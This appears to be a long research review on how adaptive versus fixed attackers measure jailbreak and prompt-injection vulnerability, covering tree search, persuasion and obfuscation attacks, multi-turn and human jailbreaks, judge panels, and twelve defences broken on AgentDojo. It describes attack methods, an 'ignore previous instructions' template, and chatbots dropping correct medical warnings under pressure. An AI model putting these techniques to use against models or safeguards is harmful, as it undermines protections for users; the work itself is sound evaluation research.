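In 2023, Chao and colleagues saw signs that safety training can make a model a worse attacker. They tested three attacker models against Vicuna. GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate, at 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral, even though it was thought to be the largest. They suggest that its safety training hindered it, but also that open models were easier to hold to the required output format. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed the effect more directly in models that write out their reasoning. Safety-trained ones often identified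 the task as adversarial and censored their own output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals does not automatically make it a good attacker. A common failure in long conversations is that the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it. A target can therefore look more or less safe depending on how skilled the evaluator's attacker is. Franco had to change attackers between rounds of testing, and warns that the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is therefore between pairs of target and attacker, not between the targets alone.

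## How much more do adaptive attackers find in jailbreak tests?

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an adaptive tree search found jailbreaks for between 5% and 9% of harmful requests against three recent Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1). A set of fixed disguises, tried on two of the models, found them for at most 1%. Feedback explains only part of this difference, because on Fable 5.1 a fixed attack with better wording did almost as well as the tree search.

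### Four attacks on three models

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, from fraud and malware to child exploitation. The attacker saw only the text that the models returned. There were four families of attack:

- Fixed obfuscation applies six set disguises to each request: an encoding, a character cipher, splitting the request into pieces, putting worked examples in front of it, a role-play, and the framing of a Wikipedia article.
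- Persuasion has an attacker model rewrite the request with a technique such as citing an expert. The attacker gets no feedback from the target.
- PAIR rewrites one prompt repeatedly in response to refusals.
- Tree search (TAP) grows several lines of prompts and keeps the most promising.

While an attack runs, a scorer model flags apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then reassess every flagged reply, which counts as a jailbreak only if at least four of them rate it harmful.

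| Attack | Prompts per request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | 6 | at most 1.0% | at most 0.2% | not run |
| Persuasion | 1, or up to 5 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (partial coverage) | up to 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | up to 24, or up to 96 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

All the rates are shares of requests. PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

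### Counting by request

The obfuscation rates in the table differ from the published ones. Franco reports 0.17% for Opus 4.8 (80 successes in 46,956 attempts) and 0.04% for Fable 5 (17 in 46,956). Each request counts as six attempts for obfuscation but only one for tree search, so these published rates aren't directly comparable with the tree-search rates. Comparing them anyway makes tree search look about 50 times as effective on Opus 4.8 and 140 times as effective on Fable 5.

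If all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 were on different requests, obfuscation worked on 80 of 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. If they were on as few requests as possible, with up to six disguises working on each, it worked on 14 requests, or 0.2%. The upper and lower limits for Fable 5 are 0.2% and 0.04%. Tree search therefore succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests as obfuscation on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5. The differences were at least 7.5 and 4.8 percentage points.

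The two attacks still differ in how many prompts they send, with six for obfuscation and 24 for tree search. If obfuscation added 18 disguises that worked as often as the first six and never on the same requests, it would reach 4.1% on Opus 4.8, less than half of tree search's 8.52%. If tree search instead used the 96 prompts that the default settings allow, matching that number under the same generous assumption would close the gap on Opus 4.8 but not on Fable 5.

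### Persuasion without feedback

Persuasion is also a fixed attack, because the target's replies don't affect what the attacker writes. On Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 597 requests and tree search on 685, a lead of 1.1 percentage points for tree search. Its lead was 5.5 points on Opus 4.8 and 4.6 on Fable 5.

Which attack does better also depends on the subject of the request. For child-safety requests on Opus 4.8, tree search reached 18.6% and persuasion reached 2.9%. For criminal and economic requests on Fable 5.1, persuasion reached 15.7% and tree search reached 11.3%.

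Franco describes persuasion as a one-shot attack, but it may have used several prompts. Franco used a tool called HackAgent, whose documentation for this attack, *PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts)*, gives a default of five techniques, including citing evidence, invoking an authority and misrepresenting who is asking. The program tries them in turn until one works. If Franco kept the default setting, the 7.63% would be an ASR@5 for a fixed adversary.

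Persuasion probably beats obfuscation because the attacker model writes a new justification for each request, whereas an encoding changes every request in the same way. In the successful jailbreaks that Franco excerpts, Opus 4.8 accepted a context the attacker supplied, such as authorised security testing, and none relied on an encoding. An evaluator who compared tree search only with obfuscation would therefore attribute some of the effect of better writing to feedback.

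It is less clear why persuasion worked so much better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, because the attacker model changed as well. Franco gives two reasons to think that the new attacker doesn't explain the whole increase:

- A stronger attacker should raise the success of all attacks by roughly the same factor, but persuasion's success rose eighteenfold and tree search's less than twofold.
- A stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, but tree search's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

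The argument from equal effects is weak. A better writer should help persuasion most, because persuasion can't repair a poor first draft the way tree search can. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

Within Fable 5.1, the same attacker model wrote the prompts for both attacks, so the small lead of 1.1 points doesn't have this problem. However, that model also scored its own tree search, whereas the earlier tests used a separate scorer. If the attacker was a poor scorer, the search may have done worse than it could have.

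### Successes in the first round

About half of tree search's successes (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1) came in the first round, which uses no feedback. These are in effect the successes of a fixed adversary with three prompts, or twelve under the default settings in HackAgent's *TAP*.

The breakdown by round totals 477 successes on Fable 5 and 670 on Fable 5.1, but the panel counted 393 and 685, so the breakdown must count successes differently. If all 393 confirmed successes on Fable 5 are among the 477, the first round produced between 41% and 63% of the 393. If all 670 on Fable 5.1 are among the 685, the first round produced between 53% and 55% of the 685.

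On those assumptions, the later rounds added between 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points to the success rate on Fable 5 and about 4 on Fable 5.1. Feedback can't have added more than that to this search, and it probably added less, because the later rounds also added attempts, some of which would have worked without feedback. Only a control with the same number of attempts and no feedback can separate the two effects.

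Neither the first round nor persuasion uses feedback, so the two can also be compared. On Fable 5, the first round alone succeeded on 2.1% to 3.2% of requests, compared with 0.42% for persuasion. On Fable 5.1, it succeeded on just under 5%, compared with 7.63% for persuasion. The strongest fixed attack therefore differs between the two models, and the measured gap between adaptive and fixed attacks depends on which fixed attack the evaluator chooses.

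### Empty replies and rejected successes

Some of Fable 5's resistance came from not answering. Across persuasion and tree search, 91.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 drew a non-empty reply, compared with 76.4% on Fable 5.1 and 56.1% on Fable 5. An empty reply can never count as harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates among answered attempts only:

| Among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
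|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 7.1 | 9.1 | 2.6 |

Among the requests that the models answered, tree search broke all three models at similar rates, and its lead over persuasion was larger on each. These rates are useful for studying how a model behaves once it engages with a request. The rates over all requests are better for estimating the risk to the public, because an empty reply gives an attacker nothing. The models may also have answered different requests under each attack, so the differences in this table may not compare the same requests.

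The choice of judge affected the results far more. The scorers flagged 6,840 apparent successes across all the attacks, and the panel confirmed 3,217 of them, rejecting 53%. The share it rejected varied widely:

| Share of flagged successes rejected | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 84.5% | 70.4% | not run |
| Tree search | 45.6% | 40.1% | 6.2% |
| Persuasion | 44.8% | 45.9% | 28.2% |

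Without the panel, PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%. The panel rejected similar shares for tree search and persuasion on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so lenient scoring doesn't explain tree search's lead on those models.

The panel also has weaknesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged replies, while the other four judges confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Requiring all five votes instead of four would lower the combined rate for persuasion and tree search from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8, from 2.72% to 0.82% on Fable 5, and from 8.19% to 4.11% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Fable 5.1 has the highest rate when the threshold is three or more votes, and Opus 4.8 has the highest when it is one or two.

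The panel also never saw replies that the scorer didn't flag, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand at scale. Franco read a random sample of unanimous verdicts on persuasion attempts against Fable 5.1, and about a fifth of those replies opened with a refusal or an educational framing. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". A judge who read only the opening of these replies would have counted them as safe.

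### Replaying a benchmark or rewriting it

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive testing more directly with CART, their closed-loop system. The fixed test sends prompts from existing benchmarks unchanged. In the adaptive test, an attacker model starts from the same collection of prompts and writes new ones based on earlier results. The same judge scores both tests. The adaptive test found a higher failure rate for every target that had a baseline, and the differences were largest for agents, where the fixed test found almost no failures. On 760 cases from three public benchmarks, the difference for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 15.07 percentage points.

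The gap between replay and adaptive testing depended heavily on the attacker. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, Zhang and colleagues tried every pairing of seven attacker models with seven judges on a set of 76 cases. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% under replay, depending on the judge, and from 8.1% to 77.0% under adaptive testing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, the failure rate was 4.1% under replay, 9.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the adaptive prompts, and 77.0% when GPT-5.5 did. Changing only the attacker therefore widened the gap from 5.6 to 72.9 percentage points.

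The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 adaptive results, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The rest came from particular attacker-judge pairings and from chance differences between runs, two sources the experiment can't separate.

CART's failure rates include invented facts, excessive confidence and refusals of harmless requests, so they aren't jailbreak rates. On the public benchmarks, explicit jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates of any category.

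They are also shares of tests rather than of requests, and the system runs more tests in categories where it has already found failures. For each category, with n tests and f failures so far, it draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which has a mean of (f + 1)/(n + 2). It then tests the category with the highest draw. This favours categories with many failures but still sometimes selects rarely tested ones. In one run of 99 tests, the first twelve covered each category once and found nothing. The thirteenth found a weakness. Of the 87 tests after the first twelve, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

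This concentration can raise the failure rate by itself. Suppose a target always fails in one of twelve categories and never in the others. Testing all the categories equally gives a failure rate of 8.3%. Sending two thirds of the tests to the weak category gives 67%, although the target is the same. Concentrating tests this way is useful for finding faults, but it makes the gap a poor measure of how much more vulnerable the target is to an adaptive attacker. Zhang and colleagues call their gaps descriptive and don't claim to have isolated the effect of any one component.

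### Optimising the system prompt

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) left the benchmark questions unchanged and adapted the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message. They started with "Always answer to the question" and used three optimisers, which other researchers had designed to improve performance on ordinary tasks, to search for system prompts that led to more dangerous answers. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous).

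SIMBA, the most effective of the three optimisers, raised the average danger score for all four targets:

| Target | Original system prompt | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 |

Gemini's small increase fits the earlier prediction that adaptive attacks add little when a target already does badly on the fixed test. But the scores aren't success rates, so an average of 0.347 could mean that about a third of the answers were fully dangerous or that all of them were borderline.

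The optimiser learns from replies during its search, but the final test uses the same system prompt for every question, so the attack is frozen by then. The increase combines the effects of feedback and extra attempts, because the optimised prompt is the best of many candidates while the baseline is a single untuned instruction. The same judge model guided the search and scored the final test, although Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with its ratings. The results apply mainly to people who can set a system prompt, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't.

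### A detector that missed every attack

An adaptive attack can also get past a defence it was not designed to evade. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector that learns only from safe examples. It groups these examples by similarities in the model's internal activity and flags any new example that is too far from the nearest group.

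On fixed test sets for Llama 3 8B, the detector rated an unsafe example as more unusual than a safe one 93.7% of the time. When set to flag 5% of safe examples, it caught 45.7% of unsafe ones. For the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the figures were 76.2% and 28.7%.

Chen and colleagues then used Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2024 adaptive attack, which adjusts a suffix until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests against Llama 3 8B and 47 of 50 against Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of them, but with 50 requests, the true detection rate could still be up to about 6%.

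Chen and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to the attacker moving second, a general weakness of static defences. Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues got past were also meant to stop jailbreaks. But in Chen and colleagues' test, the attacker had optimised only against the model's refusals, not the detector's score. Feedback helped the attacker jailbreak the model, but it can't explain how the attack escaped detection. Frozen copies of the same prompts would probably have escaped too. The detector seems to have missed a kind of attack that its fixed test sets did not represent well, and a fixed set that included these prompts could have exposed the problem.

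Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who also optimised against the detector would do at least as well. The success rates of 98% and 94% are weak evidence about current frontier models, because the targets are small and the attack dates from 2024.

### How long experts take

A success rate can't distinguish between models if the adversary eventually breaks all of them. The UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tried by the time its researcher Xander Davies gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, after the institute's work on GPT-5. Davies therefore compares models by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably produces accurate harmful help across many interactions.

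| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with release dates six months apart | about 10 minutes (earlier model) | over 7 hours (later model) |
| Two kinds of harm on one model | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The team broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, which is close to running a fixed test. Breaking the later model took hours of work. A benchmark of public attacks would have shown that the earlier model was vulnerable but might have missed the later model's weaknesses, even though experts could break both.

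Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Companies have focused their safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, which would explain why the same model can take five hours to jailbreak in that domain and ten minutes elsewhere. An average over many kinds of harm would hide this difference.

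The gap between fixed and adaptive tests may be especially large in the well-defended domains, where known prompts fail but experts still succeed after several hours. The talk gives no success rates for fixed prompts in those domains, so it doesn't test this directly. The time experts need is also a rough measure, as Davies says, and depends on their skill and the attacks they already know.

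## Does a live conversation find failures that scripted turns miss?

In most of the jailbreak tests described so far, each attempt opened a new session. Tests that hold a live conversation find failures that scripts miss. In one close comparison, an attacker that read the replies beat one that planned all its turns in advance by 6.5 to 10.5 percentage points on one set of requests, but had no consistent advantage on another. Published differences between single-turn and multi-turn tests are often much larger because they also reflect extra turns and extra chances.

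### Turns, chances and responses

Studies use "multi-turn" for three things:

- **More turns.** The adversary spreads a request over several messages, each of which may look harmless. A script can do this too.
- **More chances.** Every reply is another opportunity for the target to fail, and many attacks also retry a refused message or restart the conversation.
- **Turns that respond to the target.** The adversary reads each reply before writing the next message. By the definition used here, only this makes an adversary adaptive.

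It is hard to vary one without the others. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns to compare the risk at each length. A second model plays the user and puts pressure on the companion. A seven-turn dialogue therefore has more turns than a one-turn dialogue, but also more replies that could be unsafe and more feedback for the simulated user. (The "K" in its ASR@K counts turns, not attempts.)

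*MultiBreak* (2026) found that, with one attempt each, multi-turn prompts exposed more failures than single-turn prompts written for the same harmful aims. However, it groups its dialogues by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that every dialogue may have already worked on some model. If so, the comparison favours the multi-turn prompts.

### When the next line no longer fits

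A script's second message might ask for more detail on step three. This works if the target answered the first message with a list of steps. But if the target refused, there is no step three, so it will probably refuse again or ask what the user means. The judge then records a safe reply, although the script never put the target under real pressure.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots on teenagers' mental health. In some of its scenarios, the simulated teenager accepts or resists a safety limit, which makes sense only if the chatbot has set one. The simulator therefore bases each message on the current stage of the scenario and the chatbot's latest reply.

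Evaluators can also replay a recorded conversation, including the original model's replies, and have the target write only the next reply. Each message then fits the one before it, but the target has to continue from replies it didn't write. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) identifies the same problem in training, where the recorded replies may come from an older model such as GPT-3.5. In a safety test, a model that would have refused at turn two may be given a transcript in which it has already complied.

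Another solution is to script user messages that fit almost any reply, which works well when the user doesn't need to respond to what the model said. *PresenceBench* (2026) gives every model the same user messages in six three-turn scenarios. In one, the user changes a budget and asks for new totals, which makes sense however the model handled the first version. The benchmark also runs six simulated conversations, but uses outcomes such as the number of turns to a resolution only as diagnostics.

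A script can also work well if it comes from a successful live attack. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) took successful conversations from two multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail, dropped the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new session, where the target wrote fresh replies. For conversations of three or more turns, the last 50% to 60% of the messages were enough on average to reach about the same score. For two-turn conversations, the second message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's successes and 64% of TROJail's.

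The dropped messages may still have helped the attacker find the later ones. The average also excludes attacks that fail even in a full replay, because they have no shortest working sequence, so these figures don't show how often replay works.

*M2S*, by Ha, Kim and colleagues, rewrites human multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, formatted as hyphenated lists, numbered lists or Python code, and reports that they remained effective. Responding to the target may therefore matter more for finding the right messages than for delivering them. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) points out that a long history can also hinder the attacker, because refused attempts that stay in the conversation can make the target more resistant.

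### Human jailbreaks

An early comparison of multi-turn and single-turn attacks came from the data company Scale AI in 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They also ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences, and cited the developers' results for the fourth, Cygnet.

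| Defence | People, multi-turn | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against LAT and Cygnet, defences that had reported single-digit attack success rates. Li and colleagues summarise their results this way, but the summary doesn't fit RR, where people succeeded only 51.7% of the time, or DERTA, where the best automated attack already reached 35%.

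The comparison isn't between fixed and adaptive adversaries, because the six automated attacks included PAIR and GCG, which both use feedback. The human attacks differed from the automated ones in several other ways:

- Most of the testers had already probed at least three frontier models before release.
- They could use as many turns as they liked, and about 92% of their successes took more than one.
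- Up to three people tried each request, for up to 30 minutes each, with no limit on the number of messages.
- They could choose between three settings for how random the target's replies were.

Some of the automated attacks, however, could use the model's internals, which the human testers couldn't see. For these reasons, Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. They suggest limiting human testers to a single turn in future work, which would show how much the extra turns contributed.

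Time mattered even more in a second experiment, on a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. Human testers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined.

Li and colleagues released their successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The attacks are frozen when replayed on a new model, since the prompts don't change in response to its replies.

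### Attackers trained for one turn or several

Automated attackers allow a closer comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same method to train a single-turn attacker and a multi-turn attacker. The multi-turn attacker reads each reply and has up to five turns. They also tested the attacker from *SEMA*, which writes all its turns in advance. All three attackers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same judge scored them on the same requests from HarmBench and AdvBench.

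| Target | HarmBench: one turn | HarmBench: planned turns | HarmBench: live turns | AdvBench: one turn | AdvBench: planned turns | AdvBench: live turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 84.5% | 91.0% | 79.1% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.5% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 88.5% | 71.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.5% | 75.5% | 86.0% | 69.1% | 96.6% | 88.3% |

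The live attacker beat the single-turn attacker on every target, by 10.9 to 27.5 percentage points. The planned attacker also beat it on every target without reading any replies, so comparing the live and planned attackers better measures the value of responding. The live attacker did better on HarmBench, by 6.5 to 10.5 points, but the planned attacker did better against three of the four targets on AdvBench, by up to 8.3 points.

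Both multi-turn attackers had trained on AdvBench requests, but not the ones in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker that plans all its turns in advance may overfit to strategies that work on its training requests, while a live attacker can adjust to unfamiliar ones. This fits the earlier prediction that feedback helps most when the attacker knows least beforehand. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference in results.

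The comparison with the single-turn attacker is also uneven. The live attacker had more training, because it started from the finished single-turn attacker, and it had up to five chances to succeed instead of one. A fairer test would give the single-turn attacker five attempts too.

Extra turns don't always add much. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one agent to jailbreak another. The attacker's success rate on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. The single-turn attacker could write longer prompts, but both versions settled on about 70 tokens. In that setting, the attacker mostly needed one well-worded instruction.

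### Are extra turns just extra attempts?

Multi-turn attacks may succeed mainly because they get more attempts. In the Gemini monitor study described earlier, for example, ten adaptive turns did no better than ten independent repeats of the first turn.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much of the published success of five multi-turn attacks depends on the budget and the judge. They first ran each attack as its inventors had described it, with up to 50 messages to the target. They then allowed at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results against GPT-5:

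| Attack | Turns | Original budget and judge | At most ten messages | At most ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Planned | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Planned | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | Live | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | Planned | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | Live | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The sceptic is right about much of the published success. Chain of Attack's success rate fell by 35 percentage points when it had fewer messages, and most of the remaining success disappeared when the judges had to agree. Foot-in-the-Door's success depended little on its larger budget but heavily on a lenient judge. Retrying one strategy can also replace a more elaborate search. Over enough complete runs, Crescendo's fixed strategy, with some randomness in the wording, did about as well as X-Teaming's list of different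 strategies.

Under the strictest conditions, the two attacks that write their turns live succeeded more often on all four models tested than the attacks that plan their turns in advance. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate was 67.3%, compared with 44.7% for the best planned attack. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when Zhang and colleagues replaced its method of writing prompts with those of other attacks. They suggest that its advantage may come from making better use of the target's replies.

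This evidence is only suggestive, because the methods also differ in the quality of their messages. The three "planned" attacks aren't completely fixed, since they revise messages after refusals. Because all five attacks are multi-turn, the comparison can't show how well a single-turn attack would do with the same ten messages.

### Do the rankings change?

If every model became equally more vulnerable in conversation, a single-turn test would still rank them correctly. In a comparison published by Cisco, a security vendor, it did not. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all of them. Seven of the results show how much the order changed:

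| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

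Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models but the fourth-highest single-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but much less safe in conversation. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by about 45 points but its single-turn rate by only about 10, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the benefit.

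These differences aren't adaptivity gaps. A good adaptive attacker shouldn't do worse than a fixed one under equal conditions, so the negative figures must reflect different material, different counting or a weak multi-turn attacker. Cisco's team chose the single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates. The multi-turn figures are per attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

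Differences in safety training could also change the order. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Models given safety training on fixed, single-turn data lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests, while a model trained on live multi-turn conversations stayed safe in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

### Wearing down good advice

A conversation can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, then withdrew its warning after the simulated user played the symptom down without adding any medical information. Simulated users played down symptoms in several ways across three deployments of the chatbots.

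A scripted second message such as "it's probably nothing" could reveal the same failure, but only if the chatbot had already given a warning. Otherwise it would test something else. A simulated user can wait for a warning and then dispute it. The exchange shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how often.

Many tests of wellbeing now use simulated users for similar reasons. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used an automated auditor to play vulnerable users in conversations with nine chatbots. It scored both individual turns and whole conversations to track how risks developed.

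The results of these tests depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), another mental-health test, the simulated users wrote several paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After its developers told the simulated users to leave if they no longer expected useful answers, many conversations ended in apparent frustration. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users generally disclose more than real people, give more positive feedback and are easier to satisfy. A chatbot might therefore recognise a crisis in a simulated user who describes it openly but miss it in a real person who only hints at it.

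### Multi-turn tests before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company tests the model in conversations before release. Policy experts specify a user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages. Opus 5 passes only if it responds appropriately throughout the conversation. The election test has twelve scenarios, such as cloning an official's voice or targeting voters by psychological profile. Each runs ten times with different personas and conversation lengths.

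| Subject | Harmless replies, single-turn | Appropriate conversations, multi-turn | Multi-turn with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Elections | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The first two columns of results are for the model without a system prompt. The drop between them doesn't measure the effect of a responsive user, because the cases and scoring rules differ. Longer conversations alone could also lower the pass rate. If a model had a 96% chance of handling each turn well and its errors were independent, it would get through ten turns without an error about 66% of the time.

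The conversations still show differences between models that the single-turn tests can't, because nearly every recent Claude model scores close to 100% on single prompts in these areas. On self-harm, Claude Mythos 5 had the best single-turn score, at 99.67%, and the worst multi-turn score, at 54%. Opus 5 had the best multi-turn score, but with margins of error of 14 and 9 points, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests but about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations.

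For cyber misuse, Anthropic uses a more persistent adversary. An attacker model can call Opus 5 up to 400 times on tasks such as building ransomware. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. The attack success rate was very low. This adversary is adaptive, but rewinding also gives it many more chances than a user who cannot undo a refusal.

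## How large is the gap for agents that read untrusted content?

Some of the largest published differences between fixed and adaptive tests come from agents that read emails, web pages and other material from strangers. Nasr and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and defence on AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark. On average, a fixed attack succeeded in 11% of cases and an automated search in 83%. The fixed attack had one attempt per case and the search up to 800, so the 72-percentage-point difference isn't an adaptivity gap. A second study, with smaller models and smaller budgets, found differences of 11 to 20 points.

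### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. In one case, the user asks who is taking part in a calendar event, and the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. The benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in the calendar entry, which the agent reads during the user's task. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the agent sent the email and whether it completed the user's task.

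This makes the verdicts more reliable than those of the judge models in jailbreak tests, because whether an email was sent can be checked directly. The benchmark also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, since otherwise an agent that refused to read anything would get a perfect score.

AgentDojo's own attacks are templates whose wording doesn't depend on how the agent responds. One presents the attacker's instruction as an important message, and another tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

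An adaptive attacker can rewrite the planted text after each run, but can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the model or the software around it. How much the attacker sees varies by study. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, by Lipeng He and colleagues, the genetic-search attacker sees the agent's messages and tool calls, any errors, and whether the user's task and the attacker's task each succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' search program also gets any filter's confidence score. In both studies, the attacker can change the planted text only between runs.

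### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of four types. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection, and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) to stop jailbreaks. The table gives the success rate of the adaptive attack, with the rate for fixed attacks in brackets where both rates are available for the same benchmark.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success (fixed) |
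|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% (as low as 1%) |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% (as low as 1%) |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreak attempts | 100% |
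| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injected instructions | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injected instructions | 96% (2%) |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% (15%) |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Same | 94% (26%) |
| Filter | PIGuard | Same | 71% (0%) |
| Filter | Model Armor | Same (a proprietary Google product) | 90% (28%) |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
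| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence (23%) |

The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

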